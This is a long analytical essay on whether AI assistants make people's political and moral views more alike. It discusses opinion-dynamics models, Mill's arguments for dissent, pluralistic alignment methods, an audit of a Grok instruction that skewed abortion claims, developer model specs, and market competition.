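The most widely discussed claim about whole populations comes from a Financial Times article of March 2026, Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. It compared chatbots' replies with tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the responses come from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. On average, every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions, Grok toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini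 and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. The pattern remained when the chatbots had information about a user's political leaning.

James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the analysis, writes in UnHerd (2026) that the users in those conversations were language models, not people. Burn-Murdoch prompted half of them with opinions based on the survey. Each user's new opinion was a weighted average of its original opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's reply (20 percent).

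If that description is right, the method guarantees some convergence whenever replies are more moderate than users' views. Suppose two users stand at 1 and 9 and the chatbot answers 4 to both. They move to 1.6 and 8, and the gap falls from 8 to 6.4. If the chatbot instead leans toward each user and answers 2 and 8, they move to 1.2 and 8.8, and the gap still falls to 7.6. The analysis can therefore show where chatbots' replies lie relative to public opinion, which bears on the argument's second premise, but it assumes the third premise, that people move toward the replies.

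The 20 percent weight is also high for ordinary use. Rosen-Birch writes that it is based on a study of models built to persuade. It is about ten times the reliance (β) that the eight-week basic income experiment implies for arguments made in passing.

Other commentators expect the opposite. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel reject the idea that chatbots are an antidote to social media. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports on a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. But how certain people are of their views is separate from how much those views differ. People who grow more certain of different views become more stubborn, and in Friedkin and Johnsen's model that stubbornness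 preserves their differences. If an assistant first moves people closer together, greater certainty would preserve their agreement instead.

### A study that could detect convergence

A survey comparing heavy users of assistants with everyone else would not be enough to show that assistants make values more alike. Heavy users might resemble each other because similar people choose to use assistants heavily. They may also be younger, at an age when values are still changing. A panel measuring the same people's values before and after they took up an assistant would reduce the first problem, but their values may be changing for other reasons, such as a new job.

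Random assignment would deal with both. Researchers could offer an assistant to some towns or workplaces and not to others for several years. They would need to assign whole communities, because people who use an assistant influence people who don't, and comparing neighbours would miss that influence. Some communities should also receive an assistant with a different leaning. If assistants pull people toward the assistants' positions, the values of people with the same assistant should grow more alike, while the average values of communities with different assistants move apart.

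Researchers would have to measure the spread of people's value profiles as the main outcome, both within and between communities, and measure it again after people stop using the assistant. A simple comparison would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent fall in a standard deviation, and nearly 20,000 for a 2 percent fall. Assigning whole communities would raise both numbers, because people in the same community already resemble each other. A fall of a few percent is a realistic target, in line with the 4 percent narrowing between isolated groups that the earlier model gave at the level of reliance seen in the eight-week experiment.

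## When convergence is a loss and when it is a gain

In experiments so far, ordinary use of assistants has made people's views barely more alike, but small effects might add up and later assistants might be more persuasive. Whether a larger effect would be bad depends on what changes. People might come to agree on a fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe. They might still disagree but dislike each other less. Or everyone might abandon some value positions, such as putting tradition before independence.

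Most arguments against convergence are about the loss of value positions, which the standard deviation measures badly. If only ten people in a thousand hold a view and all ten give it up, the standard deviation hardly changes, even though the view is gone.

### Dissent as a check on error

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill makes the classic case against uniform opinion. He gives four reasons to want people to contest a prevailing view. The dissenting view may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if the prevailing view is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. In time they may also lose sight of its meaning and repeat it without letting it affect how they live.

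Losing dissent can make it more likely that nobody holds the right answer, even when the average person is right more often. Suppose five communities judge a question independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If they all adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, that chance rises to 10 percent. The difference is smaller for real communities, whose errors already overlap somewhat because they share textbooks and newspapers.

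Mill was arguing against censorship and social pressure, but his argument also applies to an assistant, even though an assistant silences nobody. People need opponents to understand their own opinions, and they lose those opponents whether the opponents are silenced or change their minds.

Mill also concedes that people will stop disputing more and more doctrines as humanity improves, and he calls this narrowing of opinion "at once inevitable and indispensable". It does good when the settled opinion is true and harm when it is false. Even when the opinion is true, people lose something by having no opponents, though Mill thinks the benefit of general agreement outweighs the loss. Teachers could make up for some of it with exercises like Socratic dialogue, which confront learners with the difficulties of their own view. An assistant could run such exercises too, but Mill observes that people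 who learn only from teachers and books don't have to hear both sides, and neither do people who learn from an assistant.

Mill's argument about partial truths seems the most relevant to values. Liberty and discipline both have merit, as do property and equality, and Mill doubts that many people can balance such opposing values fairly without hearing committed advocates of both sides. He thinks the minority side deserves more encouragement because it represents the interests that people are neglecting.

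### Different approaches to the same problem

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, extend the argument to ways of reasoning. Native American Menominee children often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. A society with both habits has two ways to think about a problem such as a dying lake. Sourati and colleagues write that groups whose members reason differently consistently outperform groups of the most able individuals. But the work they cite, by Hong and Page (2004), is a mathematical model with simulated problem solvers, and Hong and Page claim in their title only that diverse groups "can" do better.

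More recent simulations show how a community can lose useful variety. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), simulated scientists who strongly preferred theories that seemed to outperform their own ended up concentrated on a few of them. Such communities can be very good at discarding bad theories, but the best quarter of their theories got worse because too few members explored alternatives. An assistant that recommended whatever currently seemed to work best could have the same effect if most people followed its advice.

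However, work on problem solving doesn't favour permanent disagreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms help teams by keeping their solutions varied while they work toward consensus. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can do harm when a community is slow to agree on a theory that works. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who sends policy makers misleading data while scientists debate. In some cases, a longer debate made the scientists more likely to find the truth but gave the propagandist more time, so the policy makers ended up worse informed.

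It is less clear that the search for the best values ever ends. Mill wanted "different experiments of living", so that people could see in practice what various ways of life are worth. He also pointed out that a custom can be good in general and still not suit a particular person's circumstances or character. There is probably no single balance between ambition and family that is best for nearly everyone, as one vaccine can be.

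### Who has to move

Some people may also lose more from convergence than others. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which GPT-3.5, an early model, answered surveys on values and morality a thousand times. Its answers varied much less than people's did and were closest to those from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Telling a model to speak for a particular group doesn't reliably help. When researchers asked a model to give a visually impaired person's views on immigration, its answer began with a remark about possibly being unable to observe the border visually.

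Suppose four fifths of a population score 6 on some question and one fifth score 2. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward an assistant that scores 6, only the minority moves. Even if the assistant is placed at the population's average, 5.2, each minority member moves four times as far as each majority member, because the minority starts 3.2 points away and the majority only 0.8.

This is an objection to where the assistant stands more than to convergence itself. An assistant at 2 would narrow the gap just as much, but the loss would fall on the majority. Minorities can also benefit from a common standard. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that promoting a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak other dialects. That benefit is easier to accept for language than for values, because people can use a standard language to argue for their own values, but if they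 adopt the majority's values, they no longer hold the values they would have argued for.

### The price of monoculture

People might converge too far even if each of them gains by it. Thejaswi and colleagues show this for writing style, in the model where an author settles on a mixture xᵢ = λsᵢ + (1−λ)a of their preferred style sᵢ and the assistant's fixed style a. Authors now choose λ, the share of their own style that they keep, to maximize a payoff:

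Uᵢ = −(b/2)(xᵢ − a)² − (c/2)(xᵢ − sᵢ)² + [θ/(2(n−1))] Σⱼ≠ᵢ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here b is the reward for writing like the assistant, for instance because reviewers find that style clearer, c is the penalty for departing from one's own style, and θ (theta) is the value of standing out from the other n−1 authors. Each squared difference is a sum over the many features of a style.

To get simple formulas, Thejaswi and colleagues assume that each author departs from the assistant's style in a different way, say one through long sentences and another through rare words. If all authors have the same b, c and θ, and b is at least 2θ, each does best by keeping

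λ = c / (b + c − θ)

but the authors' total payoff is highest if they all keep

λ = c / (b + c − 2θ)

The second formula counts θ twice because the distance between two authors benefits both of them, while each author considers only their own benefit. The "price of monoculture" is the diversity that would be best for the authors as a group divided by the diversity that results from their own choices. Diversity here is the variance of styles, which is proportional to λ². The table uses c = 1.

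| Reward for matching the assistant (b) | Value of standing out (θ) | Share of own style that authors keep | Share that would be best for the group | Price of monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 |

If nobody values standing out, authors conform a lot and lose nothing. With b = 2 and θ = 1, every author gains by conforming, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody conformed. An author can't avoid the harm by refusing to conform, because the others still move toward the assistant and so become less distinct from that author.

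The price of monoculture can be high even when the loss of well-being is small. With b = 3 and θ = 1, authors end up with less than half of the best level of diversity. If each author's preferred style is one unit from the assistant's, the average payoff is −0.50 when nobody conforms, −0.28 when authors choose for themselves and −0.25 at best. Authors therefore get almost nine tenths of the possible gain by choosing for themselves. But the calculation leaves out readers, and the loss is larger if they benefit from variety.

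For opinions, the argument depends on whether people benefit from others' distinctiveness. Mill thought they did, because dissenters test received opinions that everyone else would otherwise have to test for themselves. But many people prefer the company of people who agree with them. This preference would make θ negative, which the model excludes. The same formulas would then imply that people conform too little. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = −1, they would keep 0.20 of their own position, when 0.17 would be best for the group.

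### What people gain from agreement

Agreement on facts is the easiest gain to defend. Mill wrote that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths people no longer dispute. If people agree on how a carbon tax would affect prices and emissions, they can focus on whether the lower emissions are worth the higher prices.

It is harder to say whether less extreme opinions are a gain. They may make compromise easier, but an opinion isn't more likely to be right because it falls in the middle of a scale. In Walter's experiment on Ukraine, the midpoint was the existing level of support, so the moderating chatbot in effect argued for the status quo. Mill gives the example of Rousseau, whose views he considered further from the truth than those of most educated people at the time. Rousseau nevertheless drew attention to things they had overlooked, such as the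 worth of a simple life. If he had been more moderate, he might have been more accurate but less effective at getting people to notice them.

Convergence can also make cooperation easier. Sourati and colleagues, who want to preserve diversity, accept that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder. But people can cooperate without holding the same values. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* that differing values, beliefs and preferences can coexist with "meta-consensus", which is agreement about the terms of a dispute. The two sides of the abortion debate have a meta-consensus if each accepts the other's value as a legitimate concern, even if each still puts its own first.

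### Whether the process matters more than the result

These arguments judge convergence by its results, and people with different values will disagree about those. Hewitt and colleagues propose to judge an assistant's influence by how closely it resembles a process that people on all sides could accept. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. They give three reasons for choosing it. People can accept the procedure without agreeing on which way opinions should move. Participants learn facts and hear considerations they would otherwise miss. And if participants change their minds, it is mainly for reasons they endorse.

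The researchers acknowledge several limits of this standard. Experts have to select the briefing material, and no selection is completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data came from the United States. Polls also go out of date, which is why the study left out immigration. An assistant might also do better than a poll, for example by supplying a fact the participants never heard.

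In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. An assistant could move people in the same direction as a poll with faulty or one-sided arguments. The researchers therefore treat a match as reassuring and a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and want developers to run other tests as well.

The polls raise a similar problem. *Change for the Better* points out that deliberation justifies a change of opinion only if the change comes from the mechanisms that theorists of deliberation have in mind. If it comes from social power or conformity, deliberation could make inequality worse. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* describes a related problem, group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. Balanced material and randomly formed groups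 should reduce that risk, but a match with a poll's average result can't show that they removed it.

Opinions grew more alike in the polls, so if the polls are a sound standard, some convergence is legitimate and some disagreement isn't worth protecting. An assistant that flatters everyone may preserve many opinions that people would give up after a fair discussion.

A fair process in each conversation doesn't guarantee a good result for the population. In the price-of-monoculture model, all the authors can end up worse off even though nobody deceives anyone or makes a mistake. We can judge whether an assistant has treated its user properly by examining the process, but we can't judge from any single conversation whether a society has kept enough variety.

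### Three hard cases

If an assistant persuades almost everyone of a disputed fact that is true, that is a gain, but how it persuaded them affects whether agreement on other facts is also a gain. People who examined the evidence can change their minds if better evidence appears, whereas people who merely deferred would have accepted a falsehood just as readily. If the assistant is right about 95 of 100 disputed facts, a population that always defers to it will be almost unanimously wrong about the other five. That may still be better than the earlier disagreement, provided some people keep checking the assistant's claims.

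Suppose an assistant moves everyone toward a moral view that later generations endorse. If the view protects people from mistreatment, they get that protection years earlier than they would have through a slower and more open debate. But the later generations' endorsement is weak evidence that the view is right, because they grew up under the assistant's influence and might have endorsed whatever it favoured. It would be stronger evidence if they had known people who lived by other values, heard the case for those values and been free to adopt them.

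In the last case, people still reach different verdicts, but the assistant has made them all weigh the same considerations. This could be meta-consensus, which *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) regards as a proper outcome of deliberation, or it could be the "quiet suppression" of half the truth, which Mill feared more than open conflict. Suppose three people are each deciding whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, and each thinks of two considerations that the others have missed. An assistant that raises all six with everyone makes their reasoning more alike without losing any of the considerations. An assistant that raises only the two most common ones makes their reasoning just as similar, but if they rely on its list, the other four disappear from all three decisions. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to record which considerations people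 had in mind before they consulted the assistant.

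## Design choices that affect the spread of views

How a developer builds and instructs an assistant partly determines whether it raises six considerations about a care home or only the two most common ones. In the models' terms, a developer can change the position that users hear (a) and how closely the answer follows each user's own view (κ). The weight users give the answer (β) is harder to control.

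### Showing, adopting or sampling positions

Developers usually train a model toward one broadly acceptable answer to each question. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three alternatives, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) summarizes. Overton pluralism has the model present several reasonable answers, and is named after the Overton window, the range of positions a society finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism has it faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism has its answers reflect how common each view is in a population.

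*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of a city considering an expansion of its car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want one with exemptions and 20 percent want no change. An Overton assistant describes all three positions to everyone. A steerable assistant answers from the standpoint of, say, people with limited mobility if the user asks for that. A distributional assistant recommends a broad expansion in 50 percent of its replies and no change in 20 percent.

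Presenting several positions preserves differences only if users read selectively. Someone who gives equal weight to positions at 1, 5 and 9 is pulled toward 5, as they would be by an assistant with a fixed position there, so the gap between isolated groups still narrows. Someone who takes in only the position nearest their own hardly moves. When users can steer the assistant, the outcome depends on which perspective they ask for. The assistant mirrors their views if they ask for their own side's case, while asking for the other side's resembles the overt conversation about basic income, which brought supporters and opponents closer together.

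Sampling answers from the whole population's views adds chance to what each person hears. Take a large, well-mixed group with convictions spread evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so that the original variance σ² is 8. If everyone gets a fresh random answer each round, the variance settles at

λ²σ² + (1−λ)²β²σ²

With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the standard deviation of views is 0.94 when the adviser's answers come from a mix, compared with 0.85 for a fixed adviser. The gap between isolated groups still falls to 0.68 of its original size, because both groups get answers from the same mix.

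To keep that gap, the assistant would have to give the two groups different answers. Let δ (delta) be the difference between the average answers they receive, as a share of the difference between their average convictions. The earlier formula for a group's average then gives

m₁ − m₂ = (S₁ − S₂) × [λ + δβ(1−λ)] / [λ + β(1−λ)]

With the same λ and β, the gap settles at 0.84 times its original size when δ = 0.5 and stays the same when δ = 1. If the assistant exaggerates the groups' differences by half (δ = 1.5), the gap grows to 1.16 times its original size. So an assistant that exaggerates the differences between groups can push them further apart than their own convictions would.

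### Whether pluralistic methods work

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, and found that 29 specified both what the model should do and whose opinions it should represent. Most of these concerned steering a model or matching a distribution of opinions. Only four tested whether a model covers the range of views, and none of the four separated the population by country or subgroup. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured misalignment but few have tried to align a model's distribution of answers with people's values.

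A reply that presents several positions can omit positions people hold (low coverage) or include positions nobody holds (low validity). Kim and colleagues' test, in which models wrote deliberately diverse essays, provides evidence on both. Gemini's main arguments were less repetitive than the human contributors' (82 percent were unique), but they covered little more than half of the distinct human arguments, so variety was a poor guide to coverage. Depending on the model, between 48 and 60 percent of the models' arguments overlapped substantially with one a contributor had made. The others may still be reasonable, since each debate had only a handful of contributors.

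Steering can move a model's answers without making them more accurate. Suppose half of a city's older residents support car-free streets. A model's answers support them 60 percent of the time by default, and 20 percent when it is told to answer as an older resident. The instruction moves the answers in the right direction but too far, so the error grows from 10 points to 30. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing both sets of answers with real responses from the group, and including questions on which groups hardly differ, because clear differences in the model's answers to those questions are stereotypes.

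A close overall match between a model's answers and a population's can also hide serious errors. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large second group choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups matches the overall 50–50 split but is off by 60 points for each group. In another example, people choose three answers 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the model gives them 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time. Only a tenth of the model's answers are misplaced, but it never gives the answer that 10 percent of people choose.

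All these tests compare a model's answers with people's opinions, but they don't measure whether users' opinions stay more varied. The methods also have drawbacks for users. A reply with several positions takes longer to read. An assistant that samples answers would give one resident in five the case against car-free streets for no reason related to that person's question, and on factual questions it would repeat popular mistakes.

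### Whose preferences a model learns

Developers adjust models partly by asking people to choose among candidate replies. When the message is from someone struggling with a loss, some people prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and others prefer a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, their choices can't reveal that difference, however varied the people are.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led by researchers at Meta, found that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. Two replies were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of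 Meta's Llama 3.3. The two dimensions analyzed ran from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from economic and physical security to self-expression.

People's preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41 percent of people's scores fell. The models leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and security-minded replies.

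The usual way to produce candidate replies is to draw several from a model independently. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four replies drawn this way included a traditional reply, and 30 percent included one that favoured security. Asking a model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values" raised the share with a traditional reply to 60 percent and the share with one that favoured security to 53 percent.

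Zhang and colleagues then tested whether Llama models could learn each of the four values from choices among candidate replies. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value better than the original model only about half the time, which is about chance. When a single model produced deliberately varied candidates, the figure was about 70 to 90 percent. A language model chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from such data, but not whether people would like the outcome.

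The researchers used varied candidate replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so developers can see where people disagree. Such data are expensive because annotators earn between $28 and $90 an hour.

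Preference data don't keep users' views apart unless the developer also changes how the assistant uses the data. If training combines everyone's preferences into one best reply, it changes only the assistant's position a, which all users still hear, and the gap between isolated groups narrows as much as before. Combining preferences may even reduce variety. Kim and colleagues report that evaluators of human preference favoured common arguments over rare ones.

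Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied examples in instruction training would be enough to diversify models' answers, because prompts alone could make models concentrate on a few answers before any such training. When they added one example of a model's sixth most common metaphor, that metaphor's share stayed between 1 and 12 percent. This is compatible with the success of Zhang and colleagues, who used many examples and trained models toward values the models could already express on request. Training can probably strengthen a familiar minority view more easily than it can introduce an unfamiliar one.

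### Leaving the verdict to the user

An assistant that recommends nothing should influence users' opinions less, because it gives them no verdict to move toward. But it still has to choose which considerations to raise. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's priorities shifted even though the assistants had instructions not to recommend anything.

Suppose that when users ask about moving for a job, an assistant lists three considerations about personal growth and one about the relationship. A user who treats the four equally gives growth a weight of 0.75. If two users initially give growth weights of 0.3 and 0.8, and each moves a fifth of the way toward 0.75, they end at 0.39 and 0.79. The difference between them falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the assistant didn't tell either user what to do.

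An assistant that always takes a middle position still narrows the gap between groups, because it draws people toward the middle. A developer could instead randomize the order and length of the considerations the assistant presents. Each user would still be influenced, but in different directions, so the effects would tend to cancel out in the average and add a little to the spread of views. Withholding verdicts, however, gives less help to people who want a recommendation. On a factual question, it could also leave a user with a false belief that the assistant might have corrected.

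### Fitting answers to the user

Personalization can preserve differences between users by raising κ, the share of the assistant's answer that repeats the user's view. In the models, this works only if people who listen to the assistant give less attention to other people, rather than less weight to their own convictions.

An assistant that adapts only to users' circumstances may still draw them all toward the same priorities, as in the earlier example of two people with job offers in other cities. If it first asks what matters most to the user and weighs the options accordingly, it leaves differences in values intact. It can still challenge the user's facts or reasoning rather than just repeat the user's views.

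Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting one person's preferences accurately is different from representing a population's disagreement. A well-personalized assistant could satisfy every user without ever telling them that other people see a question differently. Users' views would remain different, but they would lose the contact with opposing views that Mill considered necessary for understanding one's own.

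### Slower retraining and separate communities

Slower retraining makes a lasting difference only if people give up their initial views, as they do in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Separate assistants for separate communities have a clearer effect. If each assistant retrains on the opinions of one isolated group, its position settles at that group's average, and the gap between groups stays the same size (δ = 1). Each group also keeps its mistakes, and small communities may not write enough text to train a good model.

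A developer could instead combine several community-specific models into one assistant. In one method, Modular Pluralism, another model merges their replies. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* notes that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

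Choosing how to weight the community models is another problem. Suppose three models stand at 2, 5 and 8 and have equal weight, so their average is 5. If the developer splits the third community into two, each with a model at 8, the average rises to 5.75 although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting the models by population would avoid this but would give small minorities very little influence on the combined answer.

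### One sentence in Grok's instructions

Changing an assistant's written instructions is much cheaper than retraining it and can have a large effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to give readers context for a post. X has published the feature's instructions, which include four guidelines for a good response.

The researchers used 78 real posts about abortion, each from a different account, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran X's instructions on Grok 4.1 Fast, with web search and X search turned on. They collected five responses per post, each containing three claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

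For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4 percent opposed it. The researchers measured the imbalance in two ways:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

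A bias of zero would mean that Grok treated both sides alike. After allowing for repeated measurements of the same posts, the support bias was 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.38. The opposition bias was 0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08.

To find the cause, the researchers removed one guideline at a time. The first guideline, to provide context and backstory, made more of the claims neutral, while the fourth, to include relevant scientific studies, made fewer neutral. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is online slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views). Including it raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

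That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a developer might not foresee its effect without testing it on particular topics. The audit covers one topic and one version of Grok, and it relies on another model's classifications. It also didn't test the replies on readers, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. If readers did absorb the claims, the bias would move the average opinion toward the pro-life side. But Grok supported posts on both sides far more often than it opposed them, which could also make each side's posts more persuasive to their own audience and so preserve the division.

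### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave. The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, has five core values, including human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants.

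The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticizes both models that seek immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked "and help the user reflect", but it should not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

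The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included rules that models should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Both were user-level rules, which users can override, so someone who wants only one side of a question can ask for it. This is a form of steerable pluralism.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should engage respectfully with a wide range of perspectives and lean toward balanced information on political questions. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair.

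These aims concern how an assistant treats one person. An assistant could meet them in every conversation and still give millions of people the same balanced overview, with the same considerations in the same order.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not fully follow these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI has said its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version.

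OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow an earlier version of the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the models on 596 prompts covering 225 of its provisions, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall figures cover everything from following instructions to writing style, so they don't measure how balanced the models are. The prompts were also short, everyday conversations, so the test could miss any drift toward a user's view that appears only after a long exchange.

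### Expected effects

The table compares each choice with having no assistant. The theoretical results assume Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, two groups that never talk to each other, and an assistant that takes attention away from other people.

| Design choice | Average | Spread within groups | Gap between groups | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present several positions, which users weigh equally | Moves toward the middle of those positions | No change | Narrows | Theory |
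| Present several positions, of which users heed the nearest | Little change | Slightly wider | Little change | Theory |
| Argue openly against the user's view | Depends on how many people start on each side | Not reported | Narrowed | Experiment (basic income) |
| Match the whole population's distribution of answers | No change | Slightly wider | Narrows | Theory |
| Match each group's distribution of answers | No change | Slightly wider | No change; widens if answers exaggerate group differences | Theory |
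| Learn from more varied preferences, but give everyone one answer | Moves toward that answer | No change | Narrows | Theory |
| Withhold the verdict | Priorities shifted, then returned | No immediate narrowing detected | Not measured | Experiment (Rahman and colleagues) |
| Repeat the user's own view | No change | Slightly wider | No change | Theory; Walter's experiment agrees on the gap |
| Retrain more slowly on everyone's data | Same in the long run as with fast retraining | Same | Same | Theory |
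| Train a separate assistant on each group's data | No change | No change | No change | Theory |
| Instruct the assistant to moderate views | Barely changed | Not reported | Narrowed | Experiment (Walter) |
| Add a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives | Not measured; Grok's claims became more pro-life | Not measured | Not measured | Experiment on Grok's output only |

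## Competition, audits and law

A developer decides how its own assistant answers, but not how many people use it or how closely rival assistants resemble it. Competition can affect both. Outside audits could show whether users' views are converging, and laws can require such audits or restrict what developers sell. Experiments suggest that when developers retrain models on their own output, several different models keep more information than a single one. They also suggest that outsiders can find a slant in a model and trace its cause. But the experiments didn't measure whether people's values stayed more varied.

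### When more providers preserve differences

Rival assistants keep two communities' convictions apart only if the assistants give different answers and the communities mostly consult different assistants. Suppose two isolated communities have average convictions 4 points apart. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the earlier formula for groups that hear different answers gives these results.

| Distance between the two assistants' positions | Who consults which assistant | Gap between communities, as a fraction of the original |
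|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Each community uses its own | 1.00 |
| 4 points | Each turns to its own three quarters of the time | 0.84 |
| 0.4 points | Each community uses its own | 0.71 |
| Any | Both communities use the same mix | 0.68 |

If both communities divide their questions between the assistants in the same way, they get the same average answer, and the gap narrows as much as it would with a single provider. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that some apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, use more than one, though people who use a chatbot directly may behave differently.

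Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that competition makes models differ more wherever people benefit from being different. In the word game Scattergories, players might have to name a fish that begins with S, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If one player uses ChatGPT, another does better with a different chatbot, because switching chatbots changes the likely answers much more than rewording the question does. In Raghavan's mathematical model, stronger competition produces more variety, but still less than would be best overall. When language models played the game, the best model depended on how strong the competition was, and weaker models could still attract users.

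The argument applies to markets where similarity is a disadvantage, such as marketing and fiction. Someone who asks for advice about a marriage usually loses nothing if a stranger gets the same advice, so competitive pressure to differ is probably weak on values.

Providers might still cater to different audiences, as newspapers do. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that newspapers' slant followed their readers' preferences and that ownership explained little of it. But an AI company serves many language communities with one product, and adapting it to each is expensive.

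Two theoretical papers examine when competition serves users whose aims differ from the providers'. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds that a user can do as well with several biased assistants as with one that shares the user's aims, if those aims are roughly a weighted mix of the providers'. For example, if three providers weigh personal growth against relationships and give growth weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, a user who gives it 0.55 meets this condition, but one who gives it 0.3 doesn't. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users with different preferences. It finds that, under a related condition, competition serves each of them well if providers personalize their assistants. If each provider must treat all users alike, the market can settle into an equilibrium where assistants give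 users no useful information.

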